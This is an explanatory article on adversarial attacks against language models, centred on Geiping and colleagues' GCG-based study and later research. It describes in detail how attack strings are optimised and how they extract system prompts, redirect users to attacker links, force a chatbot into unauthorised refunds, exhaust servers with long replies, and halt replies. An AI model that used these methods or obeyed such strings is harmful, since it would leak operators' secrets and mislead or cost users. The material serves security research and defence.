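# "Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything": adversarial attacks beyond jailbreaks

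## What the paper asks and how its attacks are found

*Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* is a paper on the security of large language models (LLMs), the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Jonas Geiping, Alex Stein, Manli Shu, Khalid Saifullah, Yuxin Wen and Tom Goldstein, based in Tübingen and at the University of Maryland, published it in February 2024. A version also appeared that May at the *Secure and Trustworthy Large Language Models* workshop at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

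Researchers already knew that a prompt can make a chatbot say things its makers trained it to refuse. Geiping and colleagues asked whether users who can type any text can coerce a model into any behavior it is technically capable of. They granted that the question might look academic in early 2024, when most applications only returned text and the worst outcome might be a travel-booking bot that writes somebody's homework. It matters more once a model can act. In their example, a malicious message to an assistant that reads and answers email could make it copy the whole inbox to the sender and then delete the evidence.

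### Language models and adversarial inputs

A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of one. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a reply, software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The reply ends when the software picks an end-of-sequence token.

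In a chatbot, the operator (whoever runs the application) writes a system prompt, a set of instructions that precedes the conversation and is often hidden from the user. Formatting tokens mark which text comes from the operator, which comes from the user, and where the model's reply begins. But the model receives all of this as a single sequence, and nothing in its design forces it to obey one part and treat another only as data. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), calls such systems "inherently confusable".

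Developers also tune chat models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge sample replies, and training shifts the model toward the kind they prefer. A model tuned this way usually answers politely and declines dangerous requests. This training changes how probable different replies are, so an unusual input might make an unwanted reply probable again.

Researchers had found that problem in image models a decade earlier. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly and changed the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The classifier then labelled several unrelated pictures "ostrich". Random noise has a much weaker effect. In a test on handwritten digits, the classifier was still right 51% of the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while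 far smaller adversarial changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples work because neural networks behave in a largely linear way, so many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large effect. Suppose an input has 100,000 values, the weights on them average 0.01 in size, and an attacker shifts each value by 0.007. The weighted sum can then change by 7. To choose whether to raise or lower each value, the attacker uses the gradient, a list of numbers giving how fast the error would rise or fall if each input value changed a little. Anyone who has the network's weights can calculate the gradient with little computation.

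Geiping's group uses "adversarial attack" broadly, to mean an input designed to make a model behave in a way its operator did not intend. The best-known kind is the jailbreak, which makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. In a prompt injection, the model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were a legitimate instruction. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined "prompt injection", has objected that people often confuse it with jailbreaking. He says a prompt injection requires an application that joins untrusted text to a developer's trusted prompt, whereas a jailbreak targets the model's own safety filters.

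Some attacks fit neither term well. If a user types a string that makes a chatbot ramble endlessly, the user hasn't broken a content rule or inserted a third party's instructions. The taxonomy of attacks on generative AI from NIST (2025), the US standards agency, can accommodate such cases. It classifies attacks by whether the attacker wants to compromise availability, integrity or privacy, or to misuse the model. Jailbreaking falls under misuse, but most of the attacks that Geiping's group built belong to the other three categories.

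### The search for attack tokens

The method for attacking image models does not carry over directly to text, because a pixel can be brightened by a hundredth but no token lies a hundredth of the way from "cat" to "dog". Automatic searches for attacks on chat models mostly failed for this reason until *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) algorithm. The paper tested whether GCG could make a model output each of 100 harmful strings exactly. It succeeded with 88% of the strings on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 57% on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, which had heavier safety training. The best earlier method succeeded with 25% and 3%, respectively.

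Geiping and colleagues used GCG with slight changes. What they varied was the goal they gave it. Their setup divides the text that the model processes into four parts:

- *s*, the context before the attack, such as the system prompt and the start of the user's message;
- *x*, the attack tokens, the only part the search may change;
- *e*, the context after the attack, often just the formatting tokens that open the model's reply;
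- *t*, the target, which is the output the attacker wants.

In one of their experiments *s* contains the system prompt and a request to translate a Chinese sentence, *x* is 256 Chinese tokens, and *t* is a web address. Writing ⊕ for "joined end to end", the search looks for

*x*\* = the *x* that minimizes **E** [ *L*(*s* ⊕ *x* ⊕ *e* ⊕ *t*) ].

Here *L* is the loss, a number that falls as the target becomes more probable. **E** is the expected value, or average, over the contexts and targets for which the attack should work.

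For a fixed target, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, so a loss of zero would mean the model was certain to produce the target. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes this loss as the model's "surprise" at the target. If a target has three tokens, and after *s*, *x* and *e* the model gives the first a probability of 0.5, the second 0.8 given the first, and the third 0.9 given the first two, the joint probability is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36 and the loss is −ln 0.36, about 1.02. If a different attack token raises the first probability from 0.5 to 0.9, the joint probability rises to about 0.65 and the loss falls to about 0.43.

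Finding the best single-token swap by brute force requires trying every token at every position, or about 6.5 million trials for an attack of 256 tokens drawn from a set of about 25,000. GCG uses the gradient to avoid most of these trials. *ADAPT* (2026), a paper that uses GCG to study the inner workings of models, explains how a gradient can exist for discrete tokens. A model normally looks up each token in a table of vectors, and a lookup has no gradient. But the same vector can be found by multiplying the table by a row with a one for that token and zeros for all others. This multiplication has a gradient, which gives an estimate for every token in the vocabulary of how the loss would change if that token took the position.

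The estimates are rough, because a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes and replacing a token is a much larger change. GCG therefore uses them only to shortlist the most promising replacements at each position, up to 256 in Geiping and colleagues' runs. It then builds 512 candidates, each a copy of the current attack with one randomly chosen token replaced by a random choice from that position's shortlist. GCG runs the model on every candidate to compute its true loss, and the candidate with the lowest loss becomes the starting point for the next step.

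The search takes a lot of computing. Geiping's group ran between 500 and 3,000 steps depending on the difficulty of the goal, or between 256,000 and about 1.5 million candidates for a single attack. Where the context varied, they scored each candidate on 8 to 32 sampled contexts, so the longest runs could require close to 50 million evaluations. Other users of GCG report computation of the same order as the simpler runs. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), for example, counts roughly 490,000 passes through the model for 700 steps with 700 candidates each. Still, with some engineering, such as storing intermediate results for the text that never changes, Geiping's group could attack a model of 7 billion parameters on graphics cards they class as consumer-grade. To reduce the computation, *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) replaces the exact gradient with a predicted one and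 tests candidates as before.

The search is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker needs the model's weights to compute gradients. Using the finished string requires only the ability to send the model text. Zou's group found that some strings also work on commercial models whose weights the attacker never had, though Geiping's group did not attempt this.

### Attacks that work in many contexts

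An attacker rarely knows exactly what text will surround the attack, so the objective averages the loss over several contexts. Suppose one string has a loss of 0.1 in one context and 9 in three others, while a second has a loss of 1 in all four. The first averages about 6.8 and the second 1, so the search selects the second, although the first does better in its best context. With enough varied contexts, the search discards strings that depend on one particular wording, and what remains tends to be a universal attack, which also works in contexts the search never sampled. To build strings that extract system prompts, Geiping and colleagues drew contexts from a public collection of such prompts, 16 at a time, and tested the strings on prompts they had held back.

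Zou and colleagues had already measured this kind of generalization for jailbreaks. They optimized one string on 25 harmful requests to LLaMA-2-7b-chat, and it worked on 84% of 100 new ones. Averaging may not always be necessary. *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* reports that jailbreak strings GCG finds for a single request on a single model also tend to work on other requests and models. That finding concerns refusals, so it would be risky to assume the same for a target such as a hidden prompt, which changes with every context.

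### Restricting the tokens

Each search is also limited to a permitted set of tokens, which the paper calls a constraint set. For LLaMA-2, these sets range from the whole vocabulary down to 48 tokens.

| Constraint set | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 32,000 | The entire vocabulary |
| ASCII | 25,420 | Tokens made of basic keyboard characters |
| ASCII without code | 24,021 | The same, minus brackets, dots and programming keywords |
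| Non-Latin | 6,090 | Other scripts, such as Cyrillic and Chinese, and symbols |
| Non-alphabetic | 1,582 | Punctuation and symbols |
| Chinese | 700 | Chinese characters |
| Characters | 94 | Single keyboard characters |
| Invisible | 64 | Characters that do not show on screen |
| Zalgo | 48 | Marks that pile up above and below letters |

Some restrictions disguise the attack. A person who reads no Chinese may take a string of random Chinese characters for an ordinary sentence and paste it into a chatbot for translation. Other restrictions are closer to a scientific control. If punctuation alone can steer a model, the attack cannot depend on persuasive wording. ASCII is the default for a more practical reason. The search works on tokens, but a user types text, and the software may split that text into different tokens from those the search found and so break the attack. This happens less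 often with ASCII tokens. The optimizers of the time struggled to find realistic attacks within the two smallest sets.

### The model under attack and the measure of success

Most experiments target LLaMA-2-7b-chat, an open-weight chat model that Meta released in 2023. It is small enough to attack quickly, and Meta had tuned it extensively for safety. The experiments always include a system prompt that Meta had supplied with the model, which tells it to be helpful, respectful and honest and to avoid harmful content. Meta had by then withdrawn this prompt because it made the model refuse too many innocent requests. This excessive caution is useful in a study of coercion because it makes a successful attack harder to attribute to a permissive setup. The figures describe a small model of the 2023 generation.

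To score an attack, Geiping and colleagues sampled 50 responses, measured what share of the target text each one reproduced, and averaged the results. They call this average the attack success rate. Zou and colleagues, like most researchers, use that name for the percentage of attempts that succeed, which can be a very different number. A score of 90% on Geiping's measure may mean that 45 responses contained the whole target and five contained none of it, or that all 50 contained nine tenths of it and none was complete. The difference matters most when the target is useless unless complete. A web address with a tenth of its text missing usually doesn't work, but leaking nine tenths of a secret system prompt is still serious.

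The paper presents its abstract as the output of an attack, in which a long string of gibberish makes the model recite a summary of the paper. The attack partially succeeds, with a score of 62.27%.

In their simplest demonstration, the numbers test, they picked a sequence of random digits and searched for an input that would make the model reply with it. LLaMA-2-7b-chat normally starts a reply by agreeing or refusing, so without an attack the probability of the chosen digits was effectively zero. With an attack of 256 ASCII tokens, the model returned the digits every time. If each of 15 digits is one token, a probability of 0.9 per digit would produce the full number only about one time in five, so the attack must have raised the probability of each digit close to 1. Attacks made only of punctuation or only of non-Latin tokens also worked every time, but one made of single characters worked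 only 31% of the time.

The authors acknowledge that a random number is harmless and that safety training had not discouraged the model from producing one. They therefore ran the same kind of search with an obscenity as the target, which the model's training did discourage, and attacks of 8 to 16 tokens were enough to score 100%. On the numbers test, LLaMA-2-70b-chat, which has ten times as many parameters, also returned the target number every time.

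## What the four kinds of attack achieved

The numbers test shows that an attacker can dictate a model's output, but making a chatbot recite digits is of little use. Geiping's group therefore used the same search for four goals that could benefit an attacker: extracting hidden text, misdirecting people or companies, exhausting the server (denial of service), and ending the model's reply on command.

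### Extraction

Many applications in OpenAI's GPT store, where people publish customized versions of ChatGPT, get their distinctive behavior from the system prompt, so a rival who obtains the prompt can copy the product. Attackers had already extracted such prompts by hand. Geiping and colleagues made extraction harder by adding an instruction that forbids the model to reveal its instructions under any circumstances.

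For extraction, the target *t* is the system prompt contained in *s*, so it changes with every context. If *s* tells the model to act as a travel guide, for example, *t* is those instructions. A string that works for all contexts has to make the model copy whatever instructions came first, so an attacker can use it on a prompt that nobody outside the company has seen.

The main example scored 90.40% on prompts not used in the search. A harder version, which scored 54.70%, required the model to write a command that would email the prompt to the attacker. The email tool was imaginary, so this score measures only what the model wrote. Another variant made the model repeat the entire conversation up to the attack, including the user's earlier request.

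Further tests used a second collection of system prompts. Scores ranged from 40.23% on Vicuna-13b to 82.34% on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, the latter for an attack that used only non-Latin tokens. The score on LLaMA-2-13b-chat was 61.84%. Each score is for a single attack string found by a highly random search, so the ranking of the models means little.

Geiping's group also tried to learn about the model's training by searching for strings that make LLaMA-2-7b-chat refuse as reliably as possible, whatever text comes before them. The shorter strings were partly readable and full of words such as "bomb", "murder", "guns" and "tutorials", while longer ones were harder to interpret. The group took these words as a glimpse of Meta's private safety-training data and its emphasis on concrete harms and requests for action. The evidence is indirect, because a word can trigger refusals without having been common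 in the training data.

Later researchers have extracted system prompts without gradients or gibberish. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its system prompt, and it disclosed 6,973 tokens of instructions. Its subagents, which handle parts of a task, refused the same request until the researchers told Claude Code to persuade them. The group then built an agent that questions other models and ran it against 41 commercial ones in January 2026.

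The agent chooses among 28 conversational tactics, such as claiming authority or asking for a small favor before a larger one. It picks the tactic with the highest value of

*r* + √2 · √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *r* is the tactic's success rate so far, *n* is how often the agent has tried it, and *N* is the number of attempts overall. Suppose that after 10 attempts one tactic has succeeded in three of five tries and another has failed in its only try. The first scores about 1.56 and the second about 2.15, so the agent gives the second another chance. Most targets needed little of this machinery: 33 of the 41 models gave in to a single request to describe their own instructions.

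Zheng and colleagues report success on all 41 models, but for most of these models they had no true prompt to compare with. They counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts produced similar texts, both with the same tactic and with different ones, and the average similarity was at least 0.7. Agreement between attempts was a good sign of accuracy where they could check it. The prompt they extracted from Grok, xAI's model, had a similarity of 0.89 to the one xAI had published, and in experiments with known prompts the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.94.

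Still, a model that always described its general training in the same terms would pass the test too. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, an error unlikely to appear in a genuine system prompt. Only 2% of the extractions were verbatim, 29% recovered detailed rules, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines. Most of the extractions would score badly on the measure Geiping's group used, which counts copied text.

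Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, found that system prompts are harder to extract from more complex products. Using GPT-4o, they tested prompts of about 100 to more than 4,000 tokens. The longer ones contained tool descriptions, decision rules and safety instructions. A simple attack recovered less as the prompts grew, and still less when the attacker could see only the final answer.

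Li and colleagues also show how a similarity score can mislead. In their example, a prompt tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarize upcoming meetings. A version saying that the agent must refuse to do so scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a correct paraphrase scored 27. They therefore measured the share of a prompt's important terms that an attack recovered. Their own method, which reconstructs the prompt section by section and uses each recovered section to ask about the next, recovered 31% on average, against 20% for the best older method. They then placed the attack on web pages read by six agents that operate phones, browsers and computers. It recovered between 4% and 77% of the terms, while five older methods recovered none in 24 of 30 tests.

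Telling a model to keep its prompt secret seems to protect the prompt's specifics better than its gist, at least against an attack that nobody had adapted to the instruction. Zheng's group found that such an instruction lowered similarity to the true prompt by only 6% on average. A similar instruction seemed to help more in Li's experiments, where it reduced the share of important terms recovered from about 50% to 15%. But similarity in overall meaning fell much less, from 81 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

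A stolen prompt could also help with further attacks. Li's group report that a simple prompt injection succeeded 13% of the time without an extracted prompt and 77% with one. Much of that gain may come from the injection's wording, which the researchers also changed between the two conditions. The injection still succeeded 41% of the time with output from a method that had recovered under 1% of the important terms.

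### Misdirection

Unlike extraction, which harms the operator, the first misdirection attack harms the user. A user who cannot read the gibberish Chinese strings described earlier asks the chatbot to translate them, and it replies with a link the attacker chose.

Geiping and colleagues tested attacks with two web addresses. LLaMA-2 had probably seen the first, a link to a video, during training. An attack still scored 100% on the second, which was new to the model, so the attack does not need a memorized address. The results were uneven, and one run against Vicuna-7b found no string that worked. The experiments did not test whether people would click the links. In a related test, an attack scored 83.18% at making the model state a falsehood, which the model then elaborated on.

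The second misdirection attack turns a company's chatbot against the company. Geiping's group loosely modeled it on a real car dealer's chatbot that pranksters had manipulated in December 2023. The invented dealer's system prompt says that all sales are final and that the chatbot's answers are legally binding. It allows the chatbot to console angry customers but forbids it to promise them anything or to give refunds, no matter the complaint. In terms of the formula:

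- *s* is this system prompt followed by a customer's request for a refund on a $100,000 Honda Civic;
- *x* is 64 attack tokens placed after the request;
- *e* is the formatting that opens the chatbot's reply;
- *t* is a reply that gladly offers a complete refund and asks for the customer's bank details.

The rule against refunds is part of *s*, and the search doesn't represent it separately. The rule makes *t* improbable at the start, and the search looks for tokens that make *t* probable anyway. On LLaMA-2-7b-chat the attack scored 100%, so all 50 sampled replies contained the whole offer. A variant scored 42.75% on the 70b model, and another scored 79.75% on InternLM-20b, a Chinese open model. The number of replies that granted a refund can't be worked out from the 70b figure, because partial matches count toward it and a reply could grant a refund in words that the measure misses.

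The larger model was therefore harder to attack in this case, though it had failed the numbers test completely. The system prompt already stated the rule more than once, so repeating it again would probably not have protected the smaller model. A dealer would be safer if nothing the chatbot wrote could issue a refund.

### Denial of service

An attacker may simply want a model to write a long reply, regardless of its content. Each token uses the operator's computing time, so a long reply can tie up hardware that other users are waiting for.

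To make the model's replies run on, Geiping's group searched for 64 tokens, all of them words, that made the phrase "Hello There" repeated 24 times a probable reply. This was simpler than directly making the end-of-sequence token improbable, and they found it more effective. Some later papers describe the experiment as suppressing the end-of-sequence token, but the search did not target that token. Once the repetitions had broken the usual pattern of a chat, the reply turned into gibberish and continued, probably because nothing in such text resembles the end of an answer.

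Without the attack, LLaMA-2-7b-chat's replies averaged 128 tokens, and the longest of 50 was 178 tokens. Under attack they averaged 6,019 tokens, a 47-fold increase, and the longest was 7,382. When the software always picked the most probable token instead of sampling, the reply reached 14,613 tokens.

Limiting replies to 200 tokens would have defeated this attack. All 50 ordinary replies would still have finished normally, and the attack could have raised the average length by a factor of less than 1.6. Geiping and colleagues blamed the implementation for lacking a stricter limit. Without a strict limit, attacks on ordinary models still work. Manu, Guo and colleagues trained a program to write prompts for Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, using only the model's outputs (*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, 2025). In 46% of trials, Phi-3 used all of its token allowance without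 stopping.

The limit works well only if legitimate replies are short. Reasoning models, which became common after the 2024 paper, write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and difficult questions need more of them. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write short puzzles that provoke long reasoning, and tested the attack on ten models, three of them commercial. Waiting for a victim model to finish each puzzle would have taken minutes, so a small predictor estimated the reply's length from an open model's internal state in a fraction of a millisecond. The table gives the average number of tokens for five of the ten models, with attack prompts of at most 256 tokens.

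| Model | Factual questions | Competition mathematics | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (not a reasoning model) | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| Claude 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
| Gemini 3 | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |

Across all ten models, the attack drew about 16 times as many tokens as factual questions did, but only 1.6 times as many as competition mathematics. A token limit low enough to contain the attack would therefore also cut off many legitimate answers to hard problems. Filters did not help much either. A check of both prompts and replies caught only 1.6% of the attacks, because the puzzles read like ordinary ones, although it caught every prompt from an older method that produces gibberish.

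Liu and colleagues also simulated a server on which 10% of requests were attacks. With a limit of 4,000 tokens per reply, the server handled 28.5% fewer ordinary requests per minute, and attacks used 27.4% of the computing time. With a limit of 32,000 tokens, it handled 49.8% fewer, and attacks used 64.3% of the time. A lower limit therefore still reduces the damage. These figures probably overstate the danger to a large provider, because the ordinary requests were all short factual questions and the simulated machine handled one request at a time.

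Other attacks exploit models' tendency to keep reasoning about problems that have no solution. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao et al., 2026) split mathematics problems into premises and questions, then recombined them so that a question might follow premises from another problem. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and mixes the most successful candidates, selected the combinations that produced the longest and most hesitant reasoning. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-R1's average reply grew from 355 tokens to 8,817. The paper's headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, compares only the longest replies. Gemini 2.5 Flash was much less affected on easy arithmetic problems, where its average reply grew from 455 tokens to 594. The search needed about 60 queries per model and no access to weights.

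The attacker doesn't have to be the user. According to Wang and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues showed in 2025 that their OverThink attack, which inserts decoy problems into a model's input, can make the model reason for longer. If an application retrieves a web page or document containing the decoys, an innocent user triggers the extra reasoning. Liu's group tested a similar decoy attack and found it more effective on GPT-5 than their own, at 11,301 tokens, but it needed far longer prompts and barely affected DeepSeek-V3.

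Traditional denial-of-service attacks rely on large numbers of requests, which an operator can count and block. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow AI systems down, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that one ordinary-looking request can do the damage in these attacks, because the attacker controls how much computation each query requires. They recommend limiting the work that enters a computationally heavy stage and warn that limiting the results that leave it is a weaker defense. For instance, a cap on the visible answer would not limit a model's hidden reasoning. Whether the extra work causes an outage also depends on the rest of the system, such as its spare capacity and how it handles late replies.

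### Control

In the last experiment, the target *t* is the end-of-sequence token alone, so a successful attack makes the model stop before it writes anything. Geiping and colleagues drew the preceding contexts at random from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions for chat models, and looked for strings that would work after any of them. Strings of sixteen tokens were enough, perhaps because the search had to make only one token probable.

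This attack also depended less than the others on which tokens the search could use. The table compares scores on LLaMA-2-7b-chat. A dash marks a combination missing from the paper's lists of examples.

| Permitted tokens | Extraction | Refund | Forced stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASCII | 69–73% | 91–100% | 100% |
| Words | – | 100% | 100% |
| Non-Latin | 82% | – | 100% |
| Non-alphabetic | 80% | 10% | 100% |
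| Chinese | 63% | – | – |
| Single characters | – | – | 73–100% |

Some of the strings contained a carriage return, a character that sends the cursor back to the start of the line. On many displays, the later part of the string then overwrites the earlier part, which partly conceals the string.

Stopping a chatbot is a nuisance at most, since the user can ask again, but stopping an agent could matter more. An agent that screens incoming messages might end its turn without raising an alarm if one of them contained such a string. Gu and colleagues treat attacks that prevent a system from acting separately from those that slow it down, because the former add no computation, so an operator who watches for high costs would miss them.

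Geiping's group also saw a possible benefit. If people lost control of an agent, someone outside the system might be able to shut it down by getting it to read the right string, provided such attacks still work on future systems. But the end-of-sequence token ends only one reply, and the software that runs an agent can call the model again. Whoever tried to stop the agent would also need a string that worked on that particular model and a way to put it in front of the agent. If they kept such a string for emergencies, anyone who learned it could use it to stop the same model when it was doing legitimate work.

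## Why the attacks work and where they fail

The search keeps whatever tokens lower the loss, so finding a string that works doesn't explain why it works. Geiping and colleagues looked for reasons by reading the finished strings, counting recurring tokens and comparing results across the permitted token sets. Other researchers have since measured what happens inside models under related attacks.

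### Strategies in the strings

Much of the text in the strings looks like broken program code. Geiping's group suggest that these fragments make the model continue as if it were executing a program, so the rules it learned for polite conversation carry less weight, an effect they call reprogramming. Many strings also switch languages. Earlier attackers evaded safety training by writing in languages with little text online, but the search mostly picked words from widely used languages such as German, Russian and Chinese.

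Role hacking confuses the model about who wrote which part of the conversation. Some attack strings contain near-copies of the formatting tokens, while others open a bracket or quotation mark and never close it. The model then begins its reply with the target text, closes the bracket and often returns to normal, as if the target had been the end of the user's message.

Other fragments are calls to action, such as "respond Yes". The extraction strings often include words for "first", which point to the start of the conversation. The refund strings mention invented people who ask or speak, which Geiping's group interpret as appeals to authority. That interpretation is less certain, because a name followed by "asks" could also work as a speaker label, which would make it a form of role hacking.

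Human attackers had already used code, language switching and persuasion, but the group describes role hacking and the use of glitch tokens (discussed below) as new. The overlap with human methods gives some support to these interpretations of the attack strings, since the search had no human attacks to copy. However, a long string of gibberish will usually contain something that looks meaningful, and apart from the tests with restricted token sets, the interpretations are based on how the strings look.

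### Did training on code cause the problem?

Geiping and colleagues write in their original abstract that many attacks "stem from the practice of pre-training LLMs with coding capabilities". If so, the weakness will be hard to remove, because developers want models that handle both code and conversation.

Two findings support the claim. Brackets and other punctuation were among the most frequent tokens in attacks on LLaMA-2-7b-chat, along with "cdnjs", the name of a service that hosts web code. Prompt extraction also became less effective when the search could not use brackets, dots and programming keywords. It worked at least as well with only punctuation and symbols as with the default set of tokens.

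But role hacking also uses brackets, so removing them weakens two strategies at once, and the test can't show which one mattered. Attacks also work without code. A string made only of Chinese characters extracted prompts almost as well as the ASCII strings did. Its characters include the Chinese for "please", "original text" and "message", so it resembles a garbled request more than a program. The successful refund attack made only of words is a weaker counterexample, because it includes programming terms such as "filename". Geiping's group sees no evidence that any of the strategies is necessary.

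Testing a claim about the effects of training also requires comparing models trained with and without code, which the paper doesn't do. In the abstract of the workshop version, Geiping and colleagues say only that attacks tend to control a model by making it simulate code, and the evidence fits this weaker claim much better.

### How models identify the speaker

Later work gives more support to role hacking. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who wrote a passage. They placed identical passages of web text inside the formatting tokens for each of five roles: the system prompt, the user, the model's private reasoning, its reply, and the output of a tool such as a web browser. They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal state at each token to identify which role's formatting tokens enclosed the passage.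 Since the passages were the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the formatting tokens.

In a normal conversation, the classifier gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. This average was 83% when Ye and colleagues deleted all the formatting tokens, and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's. Across four models, text written in a user's style but marked as tool output still received a 76–88% probability of being the user's. The models therefore seem to represent style and formatting tokens in much the same way, and style has more influence when the two conflict.

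The researchers next studied 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file with a command hidden in a web page. The command stayed the same while the text around it varied. Before the model wrote anything, the classifier estimated how strongly the command registered as the user's words. The success rate rose from 2% in the group of attempts where it registered most weakly to 70% in the group where it registered most strongly.

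Role confusion predicted success in this test, but the test varied what the surrounding text stated about the command's source, so it provides little evidence about style. The surrounding text might also have helped in other ways, although role confusion still predicted success among attempts that named the same source. Ye and colleagues tested style directly in a separate experiment. They reworded the texts of another attack, changing the style but keeping the argument, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

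All these attacks used readable text, and the classifier was tested on models of 20 to 120 billion parameters. The study did not cover strings found by GCG, so an unclosed bracket may work differently. But if models rely so little on formatting tokens, it is less surprising that a crude imitation of one can mislead them.

### Attention

*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) points to a more specific mechanism behind GCG strings. Language models pass information between tokens through attention, in which each position receives a weighted sum of information from earlier positions. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif generated 1,200 jailbreak strings for Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, placed each one after a harmful request, and traced where its influence went.

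Most of the attack string's influence passed through the few formatting tokens that open the model's reply. When the researchers blocked attention from the attack string to those tokens, nearly every jailbreak that had worked now failed. When they took the attention outputs at those tokens from a successful attack and inserted them into a failed one, it usually worked.

To measure the string's influence, they looked at the last token before the reply. Let *y* be the total attention output there, a list of numbers, and let *a* be the part that comes from the attack string. The string's dominance is

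*D* = (*a* · *y*) / (*y* · *y*),

where the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. If *y* is (10, 0) and *a* is (9, 2), then *D* is 90/100, or 0.9, and all other text accounts for the remaining 0.1. GCG strings had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes, including handwritten jailbreaks. In some layers of the network they supplied almost the entire output, while the contribution of the harmful request nearly vanished. That may be why the request no longer triggered a refusal.

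Strings that worked on more requests tended to be more dominant, with a moderate correlation of 0.55. Ben-Tov and colleagues also weakened the strongest 1% of connections from the user's text to the formatting tokens by a factor of ten. This cut the success rate of a set of attacks from 60% to 9% on Gemma 2, 16% on Qwen 2.5 and 24% on Llama 3.1. Scores on tests of general ability fell by at most about two percentage points.

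The study covered only jailbreaks, and its three models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. The mechanism would fit the forced stop, since a model predicts the first token of its reply from this last position. It is harder to guess whether the mechanism also explains a long extraction.

### Glitch tokens

Some of the recurring tokens in the attacks on LLaMA-2 were odd strings such as "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer". These are glitch tokens, which are in a model's vocabulary but hardly appeared in its training data. They arise because developers build the vocabulary separately from the model. A program repeatedly merges neighboring pieces that often occur together in a sample of text, so a string that is common in the sample gets its own token. If that string is rare in the training data, the model learns little about the token and may respond to it erratically.

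Researchers described glitch tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-3 in 2023. Geiping's group found them by accident, because the search kept selecting them when they lowered the loss. The group listed five in LLaMA-2 and recommended that developers check vocabularies for them or build vocabularies from better data.

In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) developed an automatic way to find under-trained tokens. Tokens that rarely appeared in a model's training data tend to have unusual vectors, so they used these vectors to pick candidates. They then prompted the model to repeat each candidate and counted it as under-trained if its probability stayed below 1%. They confirmed 20 such tokens in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and their examples include "Mediabestanden" and "oreferrer". In most models, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1–1% of the vocabulary.

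Their results also support the advice about better data. GPT-NeoX, an open model trained on the same dataset used to build its vocabulary, had 10 confirmed tokens, while OLMo, which reused that vocabulary but trained on other data, had 178.

Glitch tokens persist in newer models. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) cites user reports of them in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and tested ten open models. It counted a token as a glitch if the model failed to repeat it, spell it or count its characters. This definition is much looser than Land and Bartolo's. It covers 22,026 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, whereas they confirmed 556 in the closely related Llama 3 8B. The paper's repair replaces each glitch token in the input with ordinary tokens that spell the same text, and leaves the model unchanged. It fixed 85% of the glitch tokens and broke no normal ones.

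In tests by Tang and colleagues, the repair also reduced the rate of unsafe replies to harmful requests containing glitch tokens from 23.4% to 6.1%. Removing these tokens would not stop the attacks in general, because strings made only of punctuation, which cannot contain a token like "Mediabestanden", also passed the numbers test and extracted system prompts.

Common tokens can also trigger harmful output. *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment* (2024) reports that adding one space to the end of the conversation template reliably made open models answer harmful requests. It attributes this to the contexts in which a token usually appears in the training text, which can favor a harmful continuation.

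### Does a long enough prompt always exist?

All of this concerns particular strings, but Geiping and colleagues also cite a theorem about what prompts can do in principle. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved part:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊.

Here *α* is the weight of the bad part before any prompt, and safety training makes it small. Every sentence has a behavior score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem assumes that the bad part's expected score is at most some negative number *γ*, whatever the prompt. It also assumes that the two parts are distinguishable: a sentence written by the bad part gives, on average, more than *β* units of evidence that the bad part wrote it. Under these assumptions, some prompt of

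(1/*β*) (ln 1/*α* + ln 1/*ε* + ln 4)

sentences brings the whole model's expected score below *γ* + *ε*, where *ε* is any small margin.

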